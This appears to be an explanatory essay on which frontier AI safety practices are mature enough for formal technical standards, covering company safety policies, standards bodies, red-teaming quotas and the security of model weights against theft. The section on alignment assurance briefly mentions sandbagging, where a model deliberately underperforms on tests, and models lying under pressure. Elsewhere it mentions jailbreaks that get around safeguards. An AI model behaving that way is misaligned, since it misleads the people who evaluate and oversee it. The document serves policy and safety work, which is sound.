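# Which parts of frontier AI safety practice are ready for formal standards

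## What is a technical standard, and what does frontier AI safety practice consist of?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Since September 2023, a growing number of AI companies have published policies on how they plan to prevent their models from causing severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. Each company writes and interprets its own policy, and can change it. Older industries handle much of the same work through technical standards, which are documents that many parties agree on and that an outsider can use to check a product or a company. For example, they cover the edges of toys and the risk assessment of medical devices. Policymakers and researchers have proposed technical standards for frontier AI too.

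### The meaning of "standard"

The usual definition of a standard comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, *Standardization and related activities* (2004), the shared vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The two organizations reviewed and confirmed the guide in 2024. It defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results". The document is intended for common and repeated use, and to achieve the best degree of order in its setting.

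ISO's *Consumers and Standards* defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It need not be unanimous, but an important group that keeps objecting on a point of substance can delay a text. *What are Standards?*, a guide from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), notes that consensus may also leave the finished text without detail or criteria that some participants wanted. Consensus also takes time. An ISO text that dates partly from 2012 and 2013 puts the average at about three years per standard, with a review at least every five years. Company policies change faster. *Published company policies*, an index from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4 in 2026.

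A policy that one company writes for itself does not meet the definition, however careful it is, and neither does most guidance from industry groups. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, which draws on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, Roberts and Ziosi mention a wider definition from political science that would include rules from business consortia and open-source communities, but set it aside as too broad to analyse. The narrow definition is useful because it distinguishes whether many firms do something from whether a body with formal procedures has agreed on how to do it. A technical specification is a related document that prescribes exact requirements in more detail and often takes less time and consensus to produce.

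HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from the Croatian standards body, includes a note to the definition advising that standards should be based on the consolidated results of science and technology. Some parts of AI safety have such results, but in others researchers still disagree about what to measure.

### What a standard can fix

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) sorts AI standards by purpose into terminology, process and management, measurement, product testing and performance, and interfaces. For safety practice, it helps to sort them instead by what an assessor would have to examine.

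Some standards only define terms. ISO/IEC 22989:2022, for example, defines key AI concepts and does not require anyone to change a product. Other standards set a reporting format, which specifies what facts a document must contain and how to lay them out, much as labelling rules do for packaged goods. Readers can then compare products, but the format does not specify how good a product has to be.

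A management process sets out who in an organization makes decisions, what records they keep, and how they find and correct faults. ISO 22000 sets requirements for such a process in food safety, and a firm anywhere in the food chain can use it. An assessor checks that the procedure exists and that people follow it, so a company can pass and still make a bad decision while following the procedure.

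Technical controls are specific measures, and an assessor can usually check whether they are in place. Amazon, for instance, encrypts its model data with a named algorithm and requires engineers to log in with hardware tokens.

A performance limit is the most demanding of the five because it sets a result that the product must reach, which requires a test method that everyone accepts. xAI's policy sets a similar limit for biological and chemical misuse. The company accepts a model for deployment if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test set. The figure is exact, but it has no fixed meaning outside that set, because the same model could pass or fail depending on how hard the questions are.

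### From voluntary document to obligation

Nobody has to follow a standard just because it exists. Firms adopt some standards without any pressure, as railways do when they settle on a common gauge. Roberts and Ziosi point out that advanced AI systems have comparatively little need to work together, and that firms typically adopt standards against harm to third parties only when regulators or customers press them to, or when they are concerned for their reputation.

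Law creates the strongest pressure to follow a standard. ISO describes three ways for a law to refer to one. A dated reference names a specific edition, so the legal duty stays the same when the standards body revises the standard. An undated reference means the latest edition, so a revision can change what the law requires. With an indirect reference, the authorities keep an official list of standards and presume that anyone who meets a listed standard complies with the law.

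The European Union relies on the indirect method. Roberts and Ziosi report that the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards for the EU AI Act, many of them derived from ISO and IEC texts. Once the EU recognizes such a "harmonised" standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. A company that takes another route has to show compliance with its own evidence. The standard is legally optional, but most firms will probably find it cheaper to follow than to avoid.

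A contract can also make a standard binding, though only on the parties that sign it. A government that buys AI services can therefore require its suppliers to meet a standard without passing a new law. Buyers can ask for certification, which is a statement by an independent assessor that an organization or product meets a standard. In several industries, a few dominant buyers have changed whole supply chains by demanding certificates. Roberts and Ziosi expect less of this in AI, because the customers of a general-purpose model are spread over so many sectors that no single buyer has comparable leverage.

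The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages countries to base their technical regulations on international standards, with broad exceptions where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate. One committee's text, including any mistakes in it, can therefore end up in many legal systems.

### What the developers' policies contain

METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies under nine headings.

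| Element | Policies that contain it, of 12 | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Model weight security | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation of capabilities in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
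| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| Updating the policy | 12 | none |

The counts show how many companies' texts cover a topic. They are weaker evidence that the companies agree on substance, and no evidence of what a company does in practice. For example, METR credits both Microsoft and xAI with capability thresholds, but Microsoft describes levels of ability in words, while xAI sets maximum rates on particular tests, such as the share of restricted questions that a model answers. The table is also current only to December 2025. Its entries for Anthropic, including those on halting, are based on version 2.2, which the company has since replaced several times.

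Read as a list of things people do, the policies yield eight practices, and METR's headings cover some of them better than others.

Most other safety practices depend on keeping model weights secure. The weights are the learned numbers that hold a model's capabilities, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Several companies name the attackers they aim to defend against. xAI aims to stop "a motivated non-state actor". Anthropic's list in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy included hacktivists, its own employees, and state programmes that attack broadly rather than targeting Anthropic specifically.

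Capability tests are meant to show whether a model could contribute to severe harm, most often through biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research itself. Testers ask the model expert questions, give it hacking exercises, or run uplift trials, which measure how much the model helps a novice. They also have to draw out the model's full ability with prompting, tools and further training, a process called elicitation. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, yet elicitation has the lowest count in the table.

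A capability threshold describes a level of dangerous ability. If tests show that a model has reached it, the developer commits to stronger safeguards or, in some policies, to a halt. Microsoft deliberately keeps its thresholds qualitative, citing the need for flexibility while the field's understanding is still developing. Magic, which builds coding models, put numbers into its cyber threshold, including a tenfold drop in an expert attacker's cost to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure.

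All twelve companies describe safeguards against misuse. They train models to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor for abuse, and in some cases give only vetted users access to a less restricted model.

Developers publish their safety tests of a model in a model report, also called a system card or model card. METR discusses these reports under accountability. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked risk and its reasons for deployment, with redactions where it thinks necessary.

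METR's table has no separate heading for incident handling, and the companies mean different things by it. G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, plans for breaches of its own framework. Amazon's procedures deal with reported safety incidents, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. xAI says that if it learns of an imminent and seriously harmful event, it may notify the authorities, cut off users, temporarily shut down a system, and examine the causes afterwards.

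Governance covers who inside the company approves a release and who checks that decision. Every policy addresses this, and in most the final word stays with the company's own executives or board. Provisions for outside assessment are less consistent. OpenAI will work with third parties on capability tests if it judges that a deployment warrants them, and when they are "available and feasible". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy provided for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company had followed its procedures, but not of whether the outcomes were good.

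Alignment assurance is the least developed part of frontier AI safety practice. It consists of evidence and argument that a model will act as intended, including when nobody is testing it. Google DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. OpenAI places sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, in a research category outside the risks it formally tracks. xAI, by contrast, requires a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Passing that test alone is probably weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

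### Documents that already act like standards

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to a common rulebook for these practices. Independent experts drafted it in a process organized by the European Commission. Companies sign it voluntarily, and its commitments bind only signatories. Its safety and security chapter covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act's duties apply to these providers whether or not they sign. Under Article 55 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. However, only harmonised standards provide a presumption of conformity under the Act, so the code gives signatories somewhat less legal certainty than a standard would.

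METR compares passages of the Code with the company policies, and they overlap substantially. The Code names four risks that every signatory to the chapter must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, signatories define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and they go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. They also commit to adequate cybersecurity and a clear division of responsibility for risk. Signatories decide where to draw the tiers, so this part of the Code is closer to a management process than to a performance limit.

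California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, governance and the security of unreleased weights. Developers still choose much of the content, but a company that doesn't follow its own framework now breaks the law.

The main formal standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organization runs its AI work. An independent assessor can certify that an organization meets it. The standard applies to users of AI as well as developers, and sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Roberts and Ziosi name it as one of the few international AI standards that companies, including Anthropic, have begun to use. Their interviewees attributed the low uptake of the others partly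 to competition from documents that serve much the same purpose. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, publishes technical reports, the engineering consortium MLCommons publishes benchmarks, and government AI safety and security institutes issue their own guidance and tests.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is one of the government institutes. It is preparing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system and to components such as model weights. On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one,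 according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, so "SI" in a NIST text includes ordinary systems. Agencies need not revise earlier documents, and older publications keep "AI" in their titles.

Standards bodies have so far worked mostly on the easier kinds of standards. In 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* reported that they had started with terminology and recently turned to process and management, that much remained to be done on measurement and testing, and that little of the work addressed frontier safety in particular. The candidates for further work are weight security, capability tests, thresholds, misuse safeguards, model reports, incident handling, governance with outside assessment, and alignment assurance. Which of these are ready for a formal standard now, and could that standard require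 controls and limits, or only set shared terms and report formats?

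## How can one tell whether a safety practice is mature enough to codify?

Software engineers had a similar argument in the 1990s. By 1994 there were more than 250 software engineering standards, and Fenton, Pfleeger and Glass asked in *Science and Substance* (1994) how anyone had known which practices to standardize. They concluded that most beliefs about the best way to build software rested on anecdotes, gut feeling, expert opinion and flawed research.

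That debate, together with economists' work on when to standardize, supports six tests of a practice. Do people mean the same thing by its terms? Have competent organizations converged on it? Does evidence show that it reduces harm? Would independent assessors reach the same verdict? Will the technology remain stable long enough? How much harm would a mistake do? Few practices pass all six tests, and the tests sometimes conflict.

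### Shared terms and common practice

An assessor cannot check a rule whose key words mean different things to different companies. In cybersecurity, for example, "threat modelling" means finding the threats to a system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that in frontier AI it sometimes means finding the threats that a system poses to society. Two companies could therefore comply with a rule requiring a threat model by producing unrelated documents. Developers also differ on "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to some baseline. They may take as the baseline human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. Such disagreement is a reason to standardise terminology before setting requirements that use the disputed words.

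Convergence among competent organizations is stronger evidence of a practice's maturity when they arrived at it separately. Convergence also helps a standards body reach the consensus it needs. But experts can converge on an idea that nobody has tested. Fenton and colleagues describe how this happened in software research. Someone proposed a method and worked out its benefits by reasoning. Other researchers reasoned the same way, and eventually the field took the benefits as clear, although nobody had run an experiment.

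Fenton and colleagues' main example is formal methods, in which engineers write a specification in mathematical notation and prove at each stage that the design satisfies it. John McDermid, a software safety researcher, called such mathematical approaches the best available for safety-critical systems, and an interim British defence standard made formal methods mandatory. The best-known evidence came from IBM and Oxford University, which spent twelve years rewriting the specification of parts of a large IBM system in a formal language. They claimed that the project cut costs by 9 percent and the failure rate by 60 percent, and it won a Queen's Award. Fenton and colleagues could not find the figures behind these claims in the published results. In an experiment by the computer scientist Peter Naur, formal notation often led to more defects.

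None of this proves that formal methods fail, and Fenton and colleagues wanted projects to keep using them in experiments. But the British standard made an expensive method compulsory before anyone knew whether it was worth the money. The case for requiring code inspection, in which people read through a program to look for faults, was much stronger. Researchers had compared inspection with other ways of finding faults and found it the cheapest and most effective.

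### Evidence that a practice reduces harm

Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, called a software standard effective if its proper use improves the resulting products cost-effectively. They searched the literature, ran a few studies of company standards, and found no evidence that any existing standard met their criteria. They were more worried about the wording of most standards, which made it impossible to find out whether those standards met the criteria.

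Little had changed by the 2010s. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, by Graydon and Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center, says that little was known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what it would mean for them to work. It describes reliance on an untested standard as an experiment, and as an unplanned one if nobody collects the data to judge the standard by. At a workshop the two organized in May 2014, participants proposed several meanings of "work". A standard might reduce the uncertainty in a claim that a system is safe, prevent particular known mistakes, make developers more competent, keep incompetent ones out of the market, or give certifiers the leverage to demand a better design.

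Graydon and Holloway doubt that aviation software's excellent safety record, which defenders of standards often cite, shows that the standards work. Careful developers may both follow the standard and build safe software, so their care could explain the record. Accidents are also so rare that there may never be enough data to tell a good standard from a mediocre one. And a standard that suited older systems might suit more complex or more autonomous ones less well, which is an obvious worry for AI.

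Many safety standards place stricter requirements on software whose failure would do more damage. McDermid suggested checking whether software built to the stricter levels has fewer dangerous faults. If it does not, the extra requirements are probably wasted. A positive result would be harder to interpret, because critical projects may also get the most careful engineers. Researchers could make a similar comparison for frontier AI, since developers promise stronger safeguards for more capable models, but only if companies recorded failures in a comparable way.

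A strict demand for proof would also rule out many practices that most engineers want to keep. *Standards and Reform*, a post on a mailing list for system safety engineers, ironically proposes deleting risk analysis from every safety standard, because its author knows of no case where anyone built a system both with and without it and compared the results. Code inspection would have to go too, because reading the source code does not establish how the installed equipment behaves. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a controlled trial of everything, but it gives less support to a new and costly requirement. Risk analysis has at least been used for decades in many industries. Ziosi and colleagues describe the evidence on whether frontier AI controls work as severely limited, and some of those controls have no sustained record of real use.

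NASA devised technology readiness levels to judge how mature a space technology is. The scale runs from level 1, where someone has observed the basic principles, to level 9, where a system has worked in actual missions. A safety practice could be judged similarly, by whether it has worked only on paper, in a limited trial, or in a company's daily operations against real attackers. The scale does not measure whether outsiders can check the practice, so a method could reach level 9 inside one company and still be unfit for a standard.

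### Whether assessors would agree

Fenton and Page (1993), in *Towards the evaluation of software engineering standards*, treated each standard as a set of requirements and found that an assessor could not objectively judge conformance to most of those requirements. Fenton and Neil use the traditional criterion that a requirement belongs in a standard if it is precise enough for a test to settle whether a firm complies. When such precision was not possible, standards bodies used to call the document a code of practice or a guideline.

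With fairly little effort, a standards body can find out which side of that line a draft falls on. Graydon and Holloway suggest surveying assessors to see whether they interpret the same objective in the same way. Knight (2012) proposes in *A Standard for Standards* that a standard be tried out in a "laboratory" before final publication. For AI, two assessors could independently apply a draft to the same company, and the committee could then rewrite or drop the clauses on which the assessors disagreed.

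One view from the NASA workshop is that even a vague standard can improve safety, because it lets a good certifier refuse an unsafe design and insist on a safer one. This only works if such certifiers exist. Ziosi and colleagues report that the capacity for rigorous outside evaluations in frontier AI is concentrated in a handful of well-resourced organizations.

Committees seeking precision are also tempted to require whatever is easy to count. Fenton and Neil complained that software standards concentrated on the development process and almost entirely neglected the product, although a good process does not guarantee a good product. Certification requires agreement among assessors, but they can agree perfectly about a rule that has little to do with safety, so their agreement cannot replace evidence that the rule improves safety.

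### Drafting time and the pace of change

An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi. If capability on some measure doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over a drafting period of *t* months. The table gives this factor for a doubling time of four months and, for comparison, eight.

| Drafting period | Doublings at 4 months each | Growth | Doublings at 8 months each | Growth |
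|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 4.5 | about 23-fold | 2.25 | about 5-fold |
| 24 months | 6 | 64-fold | 3 | 8-fold |
| 36 months | 9 | 512-fold | 4.5 | about 23-fold |

Suppose a committee starts work when the best models can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour. It decides to require extra safeguards for any model that can complete eight-hour tasks, which none can yet do. If the task length doubles every four months, the best models reach eight hours after a year, six months before the shortest ISO schedule ends. They can complete tasks of about 23 hours by month 18 and 512 hours, or roughly 13 working weeks, by month 36. The threshold would then cover every leading model, and probably many cheap ones, so it would no longer help a regulator identify the unusually dangerous ones.

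The tests used to measure the limit can also become too easy. Once models solve nearly every task, a higher limit requires people to write and check harder ones. If a four-month doubling continued after publication, the five years that may pass before ISO's first review would contain 15 doublings, or growth of about 33,000-fold. Few trends last that long, so this is not a forecast, but it suggests that a number chosen today may mean very little by then.

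Growth of this kind barely affects a reporting format. A developer might have to report the longest task that its model completes half the time, along with the tools, the number of attempts and the date. The entry would change from one hour to 512 hours, but the field would stay the same. New kinds of risk need new fields, but a committee can usually add these while still letting readers compare older and newer reports on the fields they share.

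Many technical controls are also safe to codify by this calculation, because their content does not depend directly on how capable models are. A rule about who may enter a server room is one example. In contrast, a rule that sets the score at which a model is too dangerous to release depends entirely on model capability.

### When to standardize, and the cost of a mistake

Economists have mostly studied standards that let products work together, but some of their reasoning also applies to safety practices. In *Some New Standards for the Economics of Standardization in the Information Age* (1987), Paul David observed that public authorities, which he called "blind giants", have the most influence over a technology early on, when they know the least about which version is best. If they wait, they learn more, but by then users have committed to one version and it is hard to switch.

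*Standards Dynamics through an Innovation Lens* (Egyedi and Sherif, 2010) classifies standards by when they appear in a technology's life cycle. An anticipatory standard comes before the products, an enabling one develops alongside them, and a responsive one records what the market has already settled. A security control borrowed from ordinary corporate IT would be responsive, while a limit on how often a model may deceive its users would be anticipatory, because there is no accepted way yet to measure how often a model does this.

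Early standards do not always hurt innovation. *The Impact of Standards and Regulation on Innovation in Uncertain Markets* (Blind, Petersen and Riillo, 2017) used survey data on German firms. In highly uncertain markets, formal standards were associated with more efficient innovation and regulation with less efficient innovation. In markets with little uncertainty, the pattern was reversed. This gives some support for writing voluntary standards early. But the study measured innovation rather than safety, and a standard that is the easiest way to comply with a law may act more like regulation than like the voluntary standards in the study.

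Codifying a safety practice too late or too early has drawbacks. While a committee waits for evidence, careless developers have no common minimum to meet. If it acts too soon, it may waste scarce experts' time and give the public false confidence. How long to wait depends largely on how easily the decision can be reversed. A clumsy report layout takes up a few days of companies' time and can be fixed in the next edition, but a faulty limit may lead a developer to publish the weights of a dangerous model, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

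High stakes therefore do not always favour a standard. They are a good reason to adopt a cheap, reversible measure before the evidence is complete, but a poor reason to let an untested method certify that a model is safe, since misplaced trust does the most damage when the stakes are high. Graydon and Holloway add that deciding whether a safety improvement is worth its cost is unavoidably political, and that research can inform the decision but not settle it.

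### Three kinds of open problem

Ziosi and colleagues reviewed each stage of risk management for frontier AI, from planning to mitigation, and sorted the unsolved problems by cause. A problem may reflect missing scientific or technical consensus, a conflict with established risk management, or poor implementation despite apparent consensus. A count of their labels gives 39 problems:

| Kind of problem | Number | Example |
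|---|---|---|
| Missing consensus | 8 | How to keep capability tests valid and reproducible as models improve |
| Conflict with, or challenge to, established risk management | 18 | How to tie the criteria for acceptable risk to actual harm |
| Poor implementation | 12 | How to make documentation reduce risk rather than only add transparency |
| No label | 1 | How to anticipate harms that appear only after other firms build on a model |

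A standards committee cannot negotiate a consensus that researchers have not reached. Its members can either agree on wording loose enough for every camp, which assessors will later interpret differently, or adopt one camp's method and make it look more settled than it is.

When a safety practice conflicts with established risk management, someone has to decide which approach should change, or how to combine them, before there is anything to codify. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Frontier developers instead set thresholds for capability, as a stand-in for risk. A standard based on their approach would entrench this departure from older industries, while one based on the aviation approach would require probabilities that nobody can yet estimate well for most severe AI risks.

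The case for a standard is obvious only when people already broadly agree on what to do but do it unevenly or not at all. A standard can then spread the agreed practice and make the results comparable.

Even so, the label needs checking for each problem. The paper counts incident reporting as an implementation problem but also lists the lack of a shared definition of a reportable incident among the main difficulties, so a terminology standard would have to come first. Other problems in the group are about incentives, such as how to obtain outside assessors who do not depend on the developers they assess. A standard can define independence, but the funding for it has to come from elsewhere.

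The number of problems found in an area is also a poor measure of its maturity. Ziosi and colleagues warn that they may have found few problems in an area because researchers understand it poorly. They leave security out of their review of safeguards, so their count can't be used to judge how mature the protection of model weights is.

### An easy control and a doubtful quota

A standard could require all staff who can reach model weights to use multi-factor login, which adds a second proof of identity, such as a hardware token, to the password. A standard could also require a fixed amount of red-teaming before each release, say, 500 hours, in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave.

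| Test | Multi-factor login for staff with weight access | 500 hours of red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed terms | Clear, once the text defines "access" | Unclear who counts as a tester and what counts as an hour |
| Common practice | Routine in corporate IT | Agreement on the activity, but not on an amount |
| Evidence | Stops an attacker who has only a password | Weak, because results depend on the testers' skill |
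| Assessor agreement | High, from settings and account lists | High, from time sheets |
| Stability | Hardly affected by model capability | Poor, because new tools change what an hour can achieve |
| Cost of a mistake | Small and easy to correct | Wasted expert time and false confidence |

The login rule passes without much argument. The committee would still have to decide whether it covers contractors and how to treat automated processes that read the weights without a person logging in. Attackers learn to get around particular second factors, so the list of acceptable ones needs an occasional update. None of this depends on how fast models improve. The rule does little against an employee who has legitimate access, and it would do harm mainly if a company treated it as sufficient protection.

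Agreement between assessors is a bad reason to adopt a quota of red-teaming hours. Two assessors with the same time sheets would agree exactly on whether it was met, but the quota would count an hour from a virology specialist the same as an hour from a temporary worker with a list of known tricks. Automated attacks make the unit even less clear, since a program can try thousands of prompts in an hour. Ziosi and colleagues write that red-teaming depends on skill, is often not rigorous in practice, and regularly fails to find faults before deployment. They cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven developers. The competition does not show how many hours those developers had spent on testing, but its results make it hard to believe that any particular number would have been enough.

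A quota may also change how people work. Fenton and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gerald Weinberg and a colleague gave each of six programming teams a different goal. Every team did well on its own goal and poorly on the other five. A developer that must show 500 hours has a similar reason to buy the cheapest hours it can find.

A reporting rule would probably work better than a minimum number of testing hours. It could require the developer to state who the testers were, what access and tools they had, how long they worked and what they found. The committee would then not have to guess how many hours are enough.

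## How much of model-weight security do existing information security standards cover?

Much of what existing information security standards require also applies to protecting model weights, although the standards were not written with frontier models in mind. RAND (2024), a US research organization, listed 38 routes to stealing a model's weights after interviewing 32 experts, most of them from government, the security industry and AI companies. The standards are relevant because thieves already use most of these routes to steal other companies' secrets.

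### Why theft defeats the other safeguards

Most safeguards against misuse, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, work only while the developer runs the model, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. The copy would keep its training to refuse harmful requests, but further training can remove that. Holding back a model after finding a dangerous ability also achieves little if the weights have already leaked.

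Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Besides the weights and computing power, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which many engineers know and which the weights may reveal. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

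Even effective weight security does not stop a customer from misusing a model through the ordinary service, and there is no point in guarding weights that the developer has already published.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

Many of the 38 attacks are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting out-of-date software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. An attacker can also avoid a strong defence by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Other attacks involve bribing an employee, getting a spy hired, tampering with a supplier's software or breaking into a data centre. A few are specific to AI, such as querying a model often enough to train an imitation of it. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods.

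The experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker. Eight attacks were probably out of reach for the three weakest classes but feasible for one or both of the two strongest. RAND used these scores to build five security levels. It generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it was meant to stop, and revised the lists of defences in further rounds with the experts.

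| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | An existing standard it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor login, access logs | First stage of the US cyber agency's Zero Trust model |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Hardware login keys, weights kept only on servers | NIST's Secure Software Development Framework |
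| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Very few ways to reach the weights, an insider threat programme | NIST SP 800-171 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data | FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material |

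Each level includes all the measures from lower levels. The last column shows that RAND expected developers to use existing standards at every level, but only as components. FedRAMP High, the strictest US government baseline for ordinary cloud services, is one of about 40 measures that SL4 adds. A developer could have a FedRAMP High authorization and still fall well short of SL4 because it lacks confidential computing or a hardware limit on outgoing data.

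SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and thought developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

### Four kinds of document

Companies often list their security credentials side by side, as if they were interchangeable. They result from different kinds of assessment.

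ISO/IEC 27001 is a management system standard. It requires an organization to decide which information it wants to protect, assess the risks, choose controls and check that they work. An annex to the 2022 edition lists 93 controls, and the organization has to justify leaving any out. An outside auditor can certify that the organization runs this process, but not that the chosen controls would stop any particular attacker.

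In a SOC 2 attestation, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's own description of its system and controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months. Only the security criteria are compulsory, so a company may leave out the separate confidentiality criteria, although confidentiality is the main concern with weights.

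NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of roughly a thousand security and privacy controls and enhancements. Many have blanks for the organization to fill in, such as how often to run a test. NIST also publishes baseline sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. FedRAMP, the US programme for authorizing cloud services for federal agencies, uses this catalogue and adds its own requirements and assessments.

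*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), which NIST publishes as SP 800-218A, is the only one of the four to deal with weights explicitly. This development profile recommends that developers allow only indirect access to weights, monitor them continuously and keep them separate from training data, and suggests that they consider banning all human access. But the profile is advice, and Booth and colleagues describe it as "not a checklist". It also leaves out deployment and operation, so it does not cover the copies of a model that serve customers.

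### Eight measures and their nearest controls

The table takes eight measures from RAND's lists and matches each with the nearest control in SP 800-53.

| Measure, with RAND's level | Nearest control | What the control requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central storage of weights (SL3) | Information Location, CM-12 | A record of where chosen information is and who can reach it | How many copies may exist, and whether copies saved during training count |
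| Tight limits on who can read weights (SL3) | Least Privilege, AC-6 | Only the access that each person or program needs | How many people that should be |
| Hardware-key login (SL2) | Multi-factor authentication, IA-2(1) and IA-2(2) | Two different kinds of proof at login | Whether one has to be a hardware key |
| Approval by more than one person (SL3) | Dual Authorization, AC-3(2) | Two approvals for actions that the organization selects | Whether copying weights is one of those actions |
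| Limits on outgoing data (SL4) | Prevent Exfiltration, SC-7(10) | Measures to stop data leaving, and regular tests of them | The permitted rate, and whether hardware enforces it |
| Insider screening (part of insider protection, from SL3) | Personnel Screening, PS-3 | A check before access, and later checks when the organization chooses | How deep the check goes and what disqualifies someone |
| Confidential computing (SL4) | Process Isolation, SC-39 | Separation between running programs | Protection against whoever controls the machine itself |
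| Attack tests by an elite outside team (SL3) | Penetration Testing, CA-8 | Tests at chosen intervals on chosen systems | The testers' skill, budget and inside access |

Every measure has a counterpart in existing standards, which is not true of most other parts of AI safety. But many of the counterparts are too general for judging whether a developer has done enough. The similar entries in ISO/IEC 27001 for screening, secure login and data leakage are no more specific.

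The limit on outgoing data shows how much can depend on one value left blank. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 185 days, which gives the security team far more time to notice. Because text is small, the slower connection could still carry roughly 30,000 tokens of answers per second. Two developers could each say that they had measures against exfiltration, even if one allowed data to leave a thousand times faster than the other.

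A standard that set a numerical limit on how fast data can leave would also have to say whether the limit applies to each machine or to the whole site. If 100 servers each hold a full copy of the weights and each may send 1 megabit per second, an attacker who controls all of them could take a different part from each and copy the full weights in under two days. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits a very useful defence that hardly affects legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

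They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. As a partial solution, RAND suggests letting researchers work with the weights through software that does not allow them to copy the file. A rule about that interface would probably be easier to agree on than a limit on how many people have access.

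Confidential computing is a harder case because the nearest control, ordinary encryption, protects a file only in storage or on its way across a network. The computer has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. Confidential computing hardware also protects them during use, even from an administrator of the machine. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the next strategic step, but it was not ready for production in mid-2024. A standard could not have required it then without specifying which hardware was good enough.

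### What a certificate leaves out

Even a precise control protects only the systems where a company applies it. ISO/IEC 27001 lets an organization define the scope of its management system, and the certificate states that scope. A developer could certify "the operation of the customer API and supporting office systems" and pass an audit of its API servers and staff laptops. The same company could be training its next model on a rented cluster at another site, where dozens of researchers can open the saved weights. The certificate would be valid, but it would not cover the cluster, which holds the company's most valuable weights.

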